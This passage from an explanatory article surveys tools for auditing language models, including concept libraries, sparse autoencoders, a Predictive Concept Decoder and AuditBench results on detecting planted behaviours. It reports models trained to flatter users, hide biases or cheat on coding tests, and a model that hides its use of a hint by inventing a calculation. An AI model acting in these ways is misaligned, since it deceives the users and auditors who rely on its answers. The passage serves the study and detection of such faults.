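The names are also a weak point. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) uses an SAE to find features in an image model, then picks their names from a large vocabulary, so a feature can only get a name that the vocabulary contains. Free-form descriptions avoid this limit but can be inaccurate. Feldhus and Kopf cite a 2023 attempt to describe all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, in which only about 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8 out of 1 for how well they predicted when their neuron would activate.

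A Predictive Concept Decoder lets the auditor ask questions about the activations. It has two parts:

- The encoder compares the activations at each token with 32,768 learned directions and passes on only the 16 strongest.
- The decoder, a second language model, receives these and a question, such as whether the model is using a shortcut, and writes an answer.

Huang and colleagues trained both parts on web text by having the decoder predict the next 16 tokens from the concepts active in the previous 16. Software then wrote a description of each direction. They also trained the decoder to answer questions about what a model assumes about its user.

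In one test, Llama-3.1-8B was asked for a very large prime number and given the answer as a "top-secret" hint. When asked whether it had used a shortcut, the model tended to invent a clever calculation. The decoder was much better at revealing the hint. However, it did best without the 16-concept limit, and without that limit people no longer have a short list to inspect.

The list can be hard to interpret. When Llama refused harmful requests, the decoder gave legal liability as the reason about half the time, and a concept related to legal contexts was active in 48 of 50 cases. But that concept's description also includes full stops and references to future events, so it may be active for many harmless requests. In an example about a male user, the relevant concepts were the names "Jeff" and "Luis", which a search for "gender" would miss. In another test, an ordinary SAE found more relevant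 concepts on average.

An auditor can also ask the model itself for topics. Rager and colleagues built software that asks a model which topics it avoids and uses each answer to look for related topics. Models can make topics up, so the software checks each one with separate requests. The safety training data for Tulu-3-8B, an open model, is public and covers 36 topics. The search found 30 of them according to the paper's breakdown (31 according to its abstract), while simply asking the model for a list found 28.

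The search was more useful on a model from Perplexity. The company had tested the model for political censorship with a fixed benchmark and found none, but Rager and colleagues found many politically sensitive topics that the model refused to discuss. Their abstract attributes these refusals to a quantized version, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. The benchmark result may therefore have been correct for the original model, with the refusals appearing only after compression.

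| Method | Source of the candidates | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed library | People, datasets or text | Anything not on the list |
| SAE | Patterns in the activations | Concepts it never separated |
| Predictive Concept Decoder | Patterns that help to predict text | Details lost in the 16-concept limit |
| Asking the model | The model's own answers | Anything it doesn't mention |

### How well different tools find planted behaviours

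AuditBench has 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a preference for one country's interests. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. An attempt counted as a success if any guess was right. This standard is generous, because a real auditor wouldn't know which guess to believe.

| Tool available in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
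|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Three tools in which a second model writes many varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
| Records of conversations based on 106 standard scenarios | 30.9% |
| Changing the activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

SAEs made little difference overall but helped in some cases. For one model with a bias against AI regulation, they raised the agent's successes from 1 of 16 attempts to 8, because features about regulation prompted the agent to ask about it. Several other tools reached 14 or 15. In another case, the SAE showed features about programming contests, which were directly relevant to a planted habit of cheating on coding tests, but the agent asked only general coding questions and missed the habit.

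The standard scenarios are the closest thing in AuditBench to a fixed list. They raised the agent's success in finding models that agree with users who are wrong from 17 of 64 attempts to 41, but lowered its success in finding models with a strong concern for animals from 60 of 64 to 37. After reading the records, the agent questioned the model only about a third as often, and in half of these attempts it used its questions to follow up ideas from the records. A list can therefore distract an auditor who is free to look elsewhere. One precaution is to have somebody do the open search before seeing the library's results.

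These results are only indirect evidence about concept libraries, since none of the 13 configurations used one. Success also depended heavily on how the models were trained. In the hardest group, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Haiku 4.5 is much weaker than the best models of late 2026, which may make better use of the same clues.

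*Pando* (2026) points out that questioning alone can often uncover the hidden information in such benchmarks, which makes it hard to tell what activation-reading tools contribute. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that results on planted behaviours may not carry over to naturally arising faults.

### A loop for extending the library

An open search and a fixed list work best together, with the search suggesting concepts and the list testing them.

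1. Run the library and measure how much of the model's output its concepts account for.
2. Collect what is left over, including outputs that the concepts predict badly and unmatched units that contribute a lot.
3. Show a language model examples with and without each leftover pattern, and have it propose several names.
4. Write or find new examples for each name, including hard negatives.
5. Test the detector on examples that played no part in choosing the name, and check whether the output depends on the concept.
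6. Add the concept, give the list a new version number, and run the new entry on models audited earlier.

*Retrieval is Enough* (2026) automates a similar search within a single activation. An agent looks up related texts, guesses a concept, computes its direction and removes that direction from the activation. It then searches again and accepts the concept only if the theme has disappeared from the results. If r is the activation and u is a direction of length 1, removing the concept leaves

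r′ = r − (r·u)u.

Suppose the leftover activation r is (0, 4) and the proposed concept has the direction u = (0.6, 0.8). Then r·u is 3.2, and subtracting 3.2u from r leaves (−1.92, 1.44). The length falls from 4 to 2.4, so the concept accounts for 1 − 2.4² / 4² = 64% of the squared length. In a layer with 4,096 axes, a random direction would account for only about 0.02% on average. The auditor still has to check that the model uses the information along this direction.

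Showing the language model examples in step 3 is probably better than asking it what the list lacks. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models review answer keys with planted mistakes. The models detected wrong entries six to seven times as often as missing ones. The study didn't test concept libraries, and extra reasoning time closed some related gaps, but a missing concept is also hard to notice on a list.

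Proposed names need their own check. In *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026), an automated reviewer sees the name and the text that activates the concept, but not the task labels. It scores how well the evidence supports the name, how coherent the evidence is, and how specific the name is. A name passes if at least two of three reviews accept it. Agreement was lower for toxicity, where the evidence often mixed abusive language with mentions of identity.

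A new concept can also be linked to an existing vocabulary, which makes later comparisons easier. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) uses an SAE to find concepts in medical text and a language model to describe them. The language model then chooses codes from a standard list of diagnoses, but only from entries that a database search returns, so it can't invent a code.

In the invented bank example, features that matched nothing in Library B supplied 35% of the loan decision. Suppose the largest of them responds to gaps in employment, and a language model proposes the name "career break". The auditor writes 200 pairs of applications that are identical except that one has a one-year gap, for childcare in 100 pairs and for travel in the other 100. The gap lowers the score in 70 of the childcare pairs but in only 12 of the travel pairs. "Career break" is therefore too broad, and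 the new entry should be "career break for childcare".

### Keeping patterns that nobody can name

Some leftover patterns will have no convincing name. The auditor can record such a pattern as "unnamed 17", with its direction, its strongest examples and its effect on the output. This follows the advice of Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim to give machine concepts their own labels. If people can learn to recognise the pattern in new examples, as the grandmasters did in chess, somebody can define it and add it to the library.

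Other models besides Steerling-8B have a built-in place for unnamed information. *Knowing the Unknown* (2026), on object detection, starts with attributes listed by a language model and learns others missing from the list. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds a separate channel for relevant information outside the named concepts. Correcting a named concept also changes this channel, because the two are statistically related. An auditor should likewise remeasure the unnamed information after every addition to the library.

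### Evidence that the loop finds more faults

No study from 2026 appears to have run the whole loop and counted the faults that the original list missed. The evidence covers separate parts of the loop. SemanticLens showed that an image classifier relied on palm trees and watermarks, through neurons that matched nothing on the list, and Concept Lens found more target concepts than a stored list did. Neither extended a library over several rounds.

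*Hodoscope* (2026) applies a related idea to the actions of AI agents. It looks for unusual patterns of behaviour without a list of known misconduct, and people then judge which are harmful. It measures success by how many actions a reviewer has to examine before finding a confirmed problem. The same measure would suit a search through what a concept library does not name.

A direct test would need faults chosen by people who haven't seen the library. Two groups of auditors would get the same amount of time and computing power, one using only the fixed list and the other also using the loop. Counting both the faults found and the false reports would show whether the extra concepts are worth the work of checking them.
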